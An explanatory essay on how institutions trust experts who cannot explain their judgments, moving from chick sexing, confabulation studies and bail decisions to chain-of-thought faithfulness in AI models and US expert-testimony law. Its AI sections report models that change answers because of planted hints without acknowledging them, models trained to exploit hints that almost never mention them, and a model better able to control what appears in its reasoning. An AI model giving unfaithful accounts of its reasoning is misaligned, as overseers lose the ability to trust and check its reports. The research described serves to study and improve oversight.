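# How institutions accept decisions from experts who cannot explain them, and what this means for AI

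## What is an expert judgment that cannot be explained?

A tacit judgment is one that someone makes by trained skill without being able to say fully how they reached it. A radiologist sees a tumour in a scan, a fingerprint examiner decides that two prints came from the same finger, and a witness recognises a face in a line-up. Each can usually offer some reasons, but none can lay out the steps between what they saw and what they concluded. Hospitals, forensic laboratories and courts act on such judgments every day, and they have come to rely on examinations, second readers, cross-examination and liability for mistakes in place of a full explanation. AI systems now contribute to many of the same decisions, and people cannot follow how those systems reach their outputs either.

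The modern discussion starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy in mid-career. His book *The Tacit Dimension* contains the often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a person who rides a bicycle well without knowing how they keep their balance, or with an entirely wrong theory of it. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and merely relies on the small muscular movements that make it up. Polanyi thought that these two ways of knowing interfere with each other, so a cyclist who concentrated wholly on the separate movements could no longer ride. He found the same structure in recognising a face, classifying an insect and diagnosing a patient. Medical students can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, but they cannot use the lists until they have practised at the bedside.

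Polanyi accepted that scientists can film a cyclist and work out how she balances, but he denied that this undermined his argument. The cyclist could ride before anyone did the study, and a beginner given a list of movements must still learn how to combine them. Tacit knowledge also need not stay hidden. In one experiment that Polanyi describes, researchers showed a person nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The person soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. Once someone had identified the syllables that mattered, people could notice them easily.

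### Chick sexing

Philosophers' favourite example of an expert judgment that cannot be explained is chick sexing. Egg hatcheries want to separate out male chicks at once, because males eat feed but lay no eggs. The obvious signs of sex, such as a rooster's comb, appear only about a month after hatching, but in the late 1920s Japanese specialists found a way to tell within hours. The sexer squeezes open the chick's vent, looks at a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and sorts the chick as male or female. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often say they have no idea how they decide. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers took an interest because this looks like knowledge without any justification.

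Horsey argues that the feeling of seeing the answer all at once can mislead. Most readers feel that they recognize words at a glance. But when experimenters ask people whether a word on a screen names a flower, they often accept "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they are converting letters into sounds without noticing. A chick sexer may likewise be using particular cues that they can't identify by introspection.

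For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to find the cue he used. They asked him to circle the part that mattered on a set of pictures, and saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Some sexers could explain a good deal of this themselves, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the claim that these experts cannot explain their judgments at all is a little exaggerated.

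People who knew nothing about the trade were then shown 18 pictures, nine of each sex. One group averaged 60.5% correct on intuition alone, then 84% after spending about a minute with written instructions on where to look and what shapes to look for. A comparison group took the test twice without the instructions and averaged 59.0%, then 54.1%. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures.

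A minute's reading does not replace those 24 years. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and the professionals, who had never worked from pictures, could not press on the bump to see how its shape changed. They reported a best accuracy of 99.4% on live birds, at 960 birds an hour, and Biederman and Shiffrar believed them because hatcheries kept careful records. More tellingly, instruction changed which pictures the novices found hard. Before it, their difficulties correlated only weakly with the professionals' (0.21); afterwards the two matched closely (0.82). The sheet apparently covered much of what the professionals relied on, though with five professionals and 18 pictures the estimate is rough. It did not cover how to handle the bird. It also left out the rare types, which sexers needed two to six years to master.

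### Four things to ask of a decision-maker

An institution that relies on a judgment may want any of four things from whoever makes it. A process explanation is a true account of what caused the decision. A justification is a set of reasons that support the decision, whether or not they caused it. A track record is evidence of how often the same person has been right about the same kind of question. The institution may also want someone to answer for mistakes, for example by paying for the damage or losing their job.

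A track record, a process explanation, a justification and accountability are different things, though people confuse them. A retired chick sexer with decades of 99% accuracy who glances at a neighbour's chick and says "male" has a track record, but she cannot say what led her to that answer, gives no reason for it and is not accountable to anyone if she is wrong. A worker who tosses a coin over each bird can explain fully and truthfully how he made every decision, but he will be right half the time. A beginner who has just read the instruction sheet can justify his answer by pointing to a round bump, but he has no track record, and the reason he gives may not be his real one. Biederman and Shiffrar found that untaught people mostly took any prominent bump for a male, so he may have judged by size and mentioned roundness afterwards. (Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely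 gives a false account of this sort.) A hatchery that put an untrained worker on the line and docked his wages for every error would have someone to answer for mistakes, but no track record, process explanation or justification.

Real hatcheries concentrated on track record and penalties. In the 1960s, one paid sexers 1 cent for each correct call and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97.2% of the time to break even. At 960 birds an hour, a sexer who was 99.4% accurate would earn about $7.50 an hour. At 95%, a level that sexers said they had reached within a few months, she would lose about $7.70. This drives out inaccurate sexers without anyone having to ask how they judge. Sexers usually showed a doubtful bird to colleagues and cut it open to check if opinions differed, but some hid possible mistakes by calling doubtful chicks male, presumably because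 nobody raised the males to find out.

### When trained intuition deserves trust

Many professionals feel as sure as a chick sexer but have no such record. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about expert intuition, since Klein had spent much of his career on its successes and Kahneman on its failures. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to supply valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to the outcome. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

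A building on fire probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander's sense of danger may rest on something real. A trader's hunch about a share is less likely to, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it. Feedback can also mislead experts about their own skill. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

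An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt confident in them.

An expert's inability to explain a judgment is not evidence against it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When researchers asked them about specific past cases, the nurses described a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later team turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses.

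An institution can use Kahneman and Klein's conditions to judge where skill can develop, but to judge whether a particular person has acquired it, the institution needs that person's track record on the specific task. Skill varies from task to task even within one profession. For example, auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at detecting fraud.

### Measuring a track record

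A tester who knows the right answers in advance can count an expert's errors without asking how the expert decides. Forensic scientists call this a black-box study. The percentage of correct answers summarizes the results badly because it mixes two kinds of error, which sensitivity and specificity measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the expert catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that the expert correctly clears.

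Suppose that 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 10 of them have, and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It detects 8 of the 10 sick people. Of the 990 healthy people, it clears 891 and wrongly flags 99. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7.5%, are therefore right. This share is low because the disease is rare. If 500 of the 1,000 people were sick, the same test would give 450 positive results, and 400 of them would be right. The example also shows that accuracy alone can mislead. The test gives the right answer for 899 of the 1,000 people, but a doctor who declared everybody healthy without examining them would be right about 990.

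Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how cautious the judge is. A radiologist who recalls every patient with a faint shadow will catch more cancers and frighten more healthy people, without seeing any better than before. Two further measures separate skill from caution. The first, d′ (say "d-prime"), treats the evidence for cases and for non-cases as two bell curves of equal width and gives the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

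d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the test above, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. If the judge lowers the threshold until sensitivity reaches 95%, specificity falls to about 68%, but d′ does not change. A judge who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.93.

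### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the accuracy of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with that of simple statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but predicted better in almost every study. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the human judges were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in 65.

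Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. People often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice, while a formula always gives the same answer. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality-test profiles and fitted a formula to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the formula nearly always did better than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein add that most of the tasks in these comparisons offered only weak cues, where consistency matters most. They know of no clear case in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that a formula then detected.

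Newer medical reviews are more favourable to doctors. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 studies of predictions about how patients would fare. The median AUC was 0.73 for formulas and 0.71 for clinicians. Both are moderate by the scale in *Clinical prediction models for the management of blunt chest trauma*, a review that reserves "good" for 0.80 and above. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the formula and 35 favoured the clinician. The formulas were better calibrated, meaning that a stated risk of 20% came true closer to 20% of the time, but only four studies compared calibration. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias, so the evidence for a near-tie is weak.

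For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that doctors and formulas missed a similar share of cases in 36 of 46 comparisons. In none did the formula both miss fewer sick people and clear more people overall. Sanders and colleagues attributed the remaining differences mostly to the thresholds that doctors and formulas used for a diagnosis. This result is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's account, since they count medicine among the fairly regular environments, where there are patterns for experts to learn.

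### Why a neural network is opaque

The formulas in Meehl's tradition are mostly short weighted sums. Anyone can redo one by hand and see exactly why a patient scored high, so the formula comes with the process explanation that the clinician cannot give. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is also a formula, but it can have trillions of weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and watch every neuron as the system works. But the weights were set by training, through many small adjustments that improved the output, rather than chosen by a programmer, and nothing in that procedure makes single neurons match human concepts. Astral Codex Ten's primer *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean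 "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A reader who sees only that neuron 1 is active cannot tell "cat" from "chair". In real networks, according to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a neuron's contribution also changes with the context. Such a network is an opaque system, meaning that people can see the whole path from input to output but cannot follow it in terms they understand.

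Researchers have made progress in explaining what happens inside language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be traced through its ordinary neurons as compactly as through the substitute units that earlier researchers had trained for the purpose. By November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) had announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. But such explanations can be less precise than they seem. Astral Codex Ten describes a unit that researchers had taken to represent "God" but that could turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. Researchers have also trained a second AI to describe the first one's internal activity in plain English. This has produced some striking results,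 but the second AI is itself opaque and tends to guess when it lacks the answer.

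## Are the reasons that people and AI systems give the real reasons?

People who cannot give a process explanation seldom say so when asked for one. Most offer a reason, and it usually sounds sensible. To test whether it is the real reason, psychologists have set up situations in which they know what influenced a decision, then asked the person who made it to explain why. AI researchers now do much the same with language models.

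### Stockings, detergents and pendulums

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they choose. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, and most looked worried by the question.

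In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they thought of in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

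People can also credit the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords too far apart for anyone to reach both at once and asked people to tie them together. When someone had been stuck for a few minutes, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging as if by accident. The person usually tied a weight to a cord and made it a pendulum within about 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had given them the idea, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found helped nobody. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

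Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour mostly work out what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than looking inward. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should give the same explanation, and this happened in one experiment. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected them, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read the passage predicted almost exactly the same thing.

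On this view, people are often right about why they acted, but no more often than a well-informed bystander would be. A driver who says she braked because a child ran into the road is surely correct, but anyone watching would have given the same reason. People are likely to be wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or does not seem capable of producing the effect.

These experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The detergent result also does not show which students the word pair influenced. If 10% of students would have named Tide anyway, and 20% did so after learning the word pair, then about half of those who named it would have done so without the word pair.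 For them, "my mother uses it" may have been the real reason.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks and when. They held that people can accurately report thoughts they are attending to during a task, or were attending to a moment earlier, as when someone talks through a multiplication while doing it. People who are asked why they did something may never have attended to the cause, in which case they can only infer it. By this standard, a radiologist who thinks aloud while reading a scan gives useful evidence of where she looked and what she considered, but her account of why a shadow looked malignant to her deserves less trust.

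To test whether people in general have special access to their own reasons, Nisbett and Wilson proposed comparing people's explanations with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. This line of research faded in the 1980s, as Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. Too many things could influence both sets of answers, and the psychologist Peter White reviewed the results and found them inconclusive. Psychologists knew of brain-damaged patients whose explanations were plainly false, but they had no agreed way to tell a true explanation from a false one in anyone else.

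### Patients with a divided brain

The best-known of those patients had severe epilepsy, which surgeons treated by cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and speech usually depends on the left half. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked why, P.S. said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

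Gazzaniga took this to show that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does. His reading relies on the idea that split-brain patients have two separate minds, which newer work has complicated. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported tests of two split-brain patients who could indicate whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, equally well in words or with either hand. But the patients could not compare an object on one side with an object on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception but perhaps not consciousness.

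If that is right, it is less clear what P.S. knew when he spoke, but his answer about the shovel was still false. The answer fits Nisbett and Wilson's account without any special interpreter, because he had a chicken and a shovel in front of him and gave the most plausible connection between them. Researchers have tested only a handful of such patients in detail, all with long histories of epilepsy, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how often other people confabulate.

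### Choice blindness

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden got healthy people to give explanations that could not be true. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those who mentioned a problem only in the interview afterwards. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. According to *Choice Blindness*, a summary by the Lund group, their reasons often fitted the face they were holding and not the one they had picked.

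The team later looked for differences between these explanations and ordinary ones. Eighty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair, and explained six of their choices. For three of the six, they were shown the face they had not chosen, and they noticed 27.5% of these swaps. After discarding the detected swaps and some faulty recordings, Johansson and colleagues had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of choices that the speaker had not made. Some were a sentence or two long. In others, the participant talked for up to a minute while the experimenter nodded and prompted them.

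The researchers counted hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and verb tenses. They also counted words like "I" and "my", which liars tend to use less. Almost none of these measures differed between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. In the longer explanations, nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the recordings from 2005. The team made about 50 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce two or three differences of that size.

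*Choice Blindness* concludes from this that confabulation may be the norm and that truthful reporting is what needs to be argued for. The evidence does not go that far, because a true account and a false one can be worded similarly even if they came about in different ways. But the result is a problem for anyone who has to judge explanations by listening to them, because people who were wrong about their own choice sounded as fluent, specific and sure as people who were right.

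Besides faces, the Lund group has found the effect with the taste of jam and the smell of tea in a supermarket, with moral opinions on current political issues, and with voting intentions in the week before the 2010 Swedish election.

Another reading is that the participants' preferences had changed, and their reasons accurately described how they felt as they spoke. Most people care little which of two strangers is prettier, and someone who receives a photograph as their own choice may come to like it better. The Lund group's experiments support part of this reading, since people who chose again after a swap tended to favour the face they had originally rejected. A changed preference may explain why participants sounded so sincere, but it does not make their answers true. The experimenter had asked why they made their original choice, and a liking that began after the swap cannot have caused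 that choice.

### What English magistrates said and did

A four-second choice between photographs has no consequences, so it may be weak evidence about trained people doing their own jobs. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) studied English magistrates, mostly part-time lay judges, who decide the vast majority of criminal cases. Whenever magistrates adjourn a case, they must release the defendant unconditionally, release the defendant on conditions such as living at a certain address, or keep the defendant in custody until the next hearing.

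Observers in two courts recorded 342 of these decisions, along with up to 25 features of each case. Dhami then looked for a rule that would predict whether the magistrates had released the defendant unconditionally or done something harsher. A short checklist worked best. In one court, it consisted of three questions, taken in order: whether the prosecution had asked for conditions or opposed bail, whether the previous court had imposed conditions or custody, and whether the police had done so. A "yes" at any point predicted a harsher decision, and three answers of "no" predicted unconditional release. The checklist ignored everything else, including the seriousness of the offence. It correctly predicted about 92% of decisions in cases that Dhami had held back for testing, compared with 80% for a rule that weighed all the features together. In the other court, a similar checklist that began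 with previous convictions was right about 86% of the time, compared with 73% for the rule that used all the features.

Dhami also asked the magistrates which information mattered to them, and about half replied. Most named factors that bail law requires them to consider. Two mentioned the prosecution's request, and two mentioned the previous court's decision. Nobody in either court mentioned the police's decision. In court, the magistrates had announced reasons in fewer than one case in five, and these were mostly the standard ones printed on the bail form.

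*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), the journal article on the same research, calls this "passing the buck". Following the prosecution matters more because the article found no significant relation between the earlier decisions of police and prosecutors and the characteristics of the case. Even so, a rule that predicts a decision need not describe how anyone reached it. Magistrates and prosecutors may have reacted to something that the observers did not record, such as the defendant's manner. The magistrates may also have known that they relied on the prosecutor, and preferred to give the official answer. Courts have the same difficulty when they ask a lawyer why he or she removed a juror.

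A separate experiment compared more directly the factors that magistrates said they weighed with those that predicted their decisions. Dhami sent invented cases to magistrates around the country, and 81 replied. In the 27 main cases, she varied nine facts independently so that the effect of each could be separated from the others. The magistrates decided each case and then ranked the nine facts by importance. The average correlation between a magistrate's ranking and the ranking that best fitted his or her decisions was 0.09, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Only one of the 81 correlations was statistically significant. For 61 magistrates, the best-fitting model used a single fact, and 13 of them had named that fact as the most important, compared with about seven expected from guessing. The models for 14 magistrates used the defendant's sex, which magistrates generally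 ranked as unimportant.

Part of this mismatch must come from the method. Each model was based on only 27 decisions, and the models were right on just 66% of new cases, compared with 50% by chance. A magistrate's true priorities could therefore differ a good deal from those Dhami inferred. Her broader claim that judges rely on one fact at a time is also in doubt. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) compared the checklist with weighted rules on 639 traffic-court files and did not reproduce the checklist's advantage. The evidence that the magistrates had poor insight into their decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what drove those decisions.

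### Planting a hint in a language model

Current language models usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. Developers call this text a chain of thought. It resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon trusted. Such a record from an opaque system would be very useful, provided it was faithful, meaning that the stated reasons matched what actually produced the system's output.

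The usual test is a version of the stocking experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version they arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, and in another they added a suggested answer from a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

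Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so readers could not treat length as a sign of honesty. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

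Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of Anthropic's six kinds. The hints changed 10,276 answers, a little over a quarter of those given with a hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others, with a rate of 53.9% for a user's opinion and 35.5% for an appeal to consistency.

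These percentages depend partly on how the answers are classified. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that consisted of a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, though a short answer may simply leave out most of what came before. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

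### Other ways for written reasoning to mislead

A model that passes the hint test may still produce unfaithful explanations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of failure. First, a model may settle on its answer at the start and then generate an argument for it, which hint tests are designed to catch. Second, it may need the extra computation that comes with producing more text, although the words do not reflect that computation. To detect this, researchers alter or cut short the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Third, the exact choice of words may carry information that a human reader cannot see. If so, replacing the text with a paraphrase that has the same apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

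No leading developer publishes results from all of these tests, and the published results are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's reports on its recent models consistently record some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model. It also found that Astra was substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A model would probably need this ability to disguise its reasoning on purpose, though having the ability does not make the reasoning false.

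Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. When the model does not need it, it can keep writing long after the answer is fixed. A model that needs to write less may therefore leave a less reliable record of how it reached its answer, even if nobody has trained it to hide anything.

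### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Researchers can sometimes compare a neural network's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the total, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

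The explanation was a good justification, since the school method does give 95, but it was a false account of the model's process. This looks much like what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The model had learned from human writing how people say they add, and had separately developed its own way of adding during training. When asked how it got the answer, it gave the standard account. However, the model produced this sum in one step, with no written working. When a model multiplies long numbers in writing and uses each line to produce the next, the working can be a real part of how it gets the answer.

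### Evidence of accurate self-report

Hint tests can only find failures, and they find fewer as newer models become harder to sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took another approach and asked whether an explanation helps an outsider to predict what the model will do next. In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score, which Mayne and colleagues call normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

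NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The score would be 100% if the explanation made every guess correct, and negative if it made the guesses worse.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

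A plausible explanation might help with prediction no matter who wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's own explanation with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. This is close to the comparison between people and observers that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, so the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small. The outsiders' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a well-informed outsider could have written most of what makes a self-explanation useful.

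Other experiments have tested for self-knowledge more directly. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better. At Anthropic, Jack Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity corresponding to a concept, added it to a Claude model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. Its correct reports are hard to explain by general knowledge about how minds work, because nothing in the conversation pointed to the concept.

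### What researchers can measure in a model but not in a person

Shoppers remember which stockings they chose, so Nisbett and Wilson could not repeat the test afresh on the same person. They had to compare groups and estimate how many people the position of the stockings had influenced. A researcher can ask a language model a question, then ask it again with one word changed, and the model will have no memory of the first run. Young could therefore identify which answers changed when a hint was present and check the explanation for each one. Many models give varying answers to the same question, but researchers can repeat a run often enough to measure the variation. By comparison, Dhami could include only seven repeated cases in each magistrate's booklet.

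Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning partway through, by deleting a step, inserting a mistake or rewording an argument, and then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. No one can edit a magistrate's thoughts this way during a bail hearing, and the Lund group's card trick altered the outcome only after people had chosen.

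Researchers can record and alter the activity of every neuron in an AI model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes several ways to use this to check a chain of thought. One is to make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and see whether its answer changes. Others involve looking for the content of the written reasoning among the model's internal features, or in the circuits that connect them. Brain scanners record activity in people too, but far too coarsely to follow a single decision from start to finish.

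Even with complete access to a model, researchers have no record of its real reasons to check its explanations against. Each method defines faithfulness for a particular kind of task, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that the results may not carry over to other tasks or models. Outsiders also usually cannot examine the weights or full chains of thought of the most capable commercial models, though anyone with enough computing power can run these experiments on a model whose weights are public. Developers worry that competitors would train on the raw chains of thought, and that these sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers open the chains of thought to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators. Some developers have already shared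 them with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms.

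## When will a court hear an expert who relies on experience?

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury should hear an expert whose main support for an opinion is having seen many similar cases. The judge rules on this question, called admissibility, when one side objects to the other's expert. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury decides how much weight it deserves. Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, but experts may give opinions about events they never witnessed, so judges look for some assurance that the opinions are reliable. A judge cannot rerun an expert's reasoning with one fact changed, as researchers can with a language model.

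### From general acceptance to reliability

For much of the twentieth century, judges got that assurance from other specialists. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit refused to let an expert testify about a lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court required a technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one. Federal and state courts widely adopted the test. It saves judges from learning the science, but it depends on what a field's members think of their own methods, and the members of an unreliable field may all accept its methods.

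In 1975 the new Federal Rules of Evidence replaced much of the older case law. Rule 702 allowed anyone qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education" to give an expert opinion that would help the jury, and it did not mention general acceptance. The Supreme Court took up the difference in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, explains that *Daubert* made trial judges responsible for deciding whether an expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. The justices suggested four factors:

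- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control its use;
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Denbeaux and Risinger, in *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability* (2003), point out that only testing and error rates bear directly on whether a technique works. Peer review and general acceptance reflect colleagues' opinions, so they have the same weakness as the *Frye* test.

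The justices sent the Bendectin case back to the appeals court, which excluded the families' experts again. The court objected that the experts had offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability.

Courts can also exclude experts who cite plenty of research. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *GE v Joiner* (1997), a man with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on four studies of people exposed at work. Two found extra lung cancers but did not link them to PCBs. The third concerned a particular mineral oil, and the people in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The justices upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, holding that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert". *Ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself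 said it", means a claim supported only by the speaker's word.

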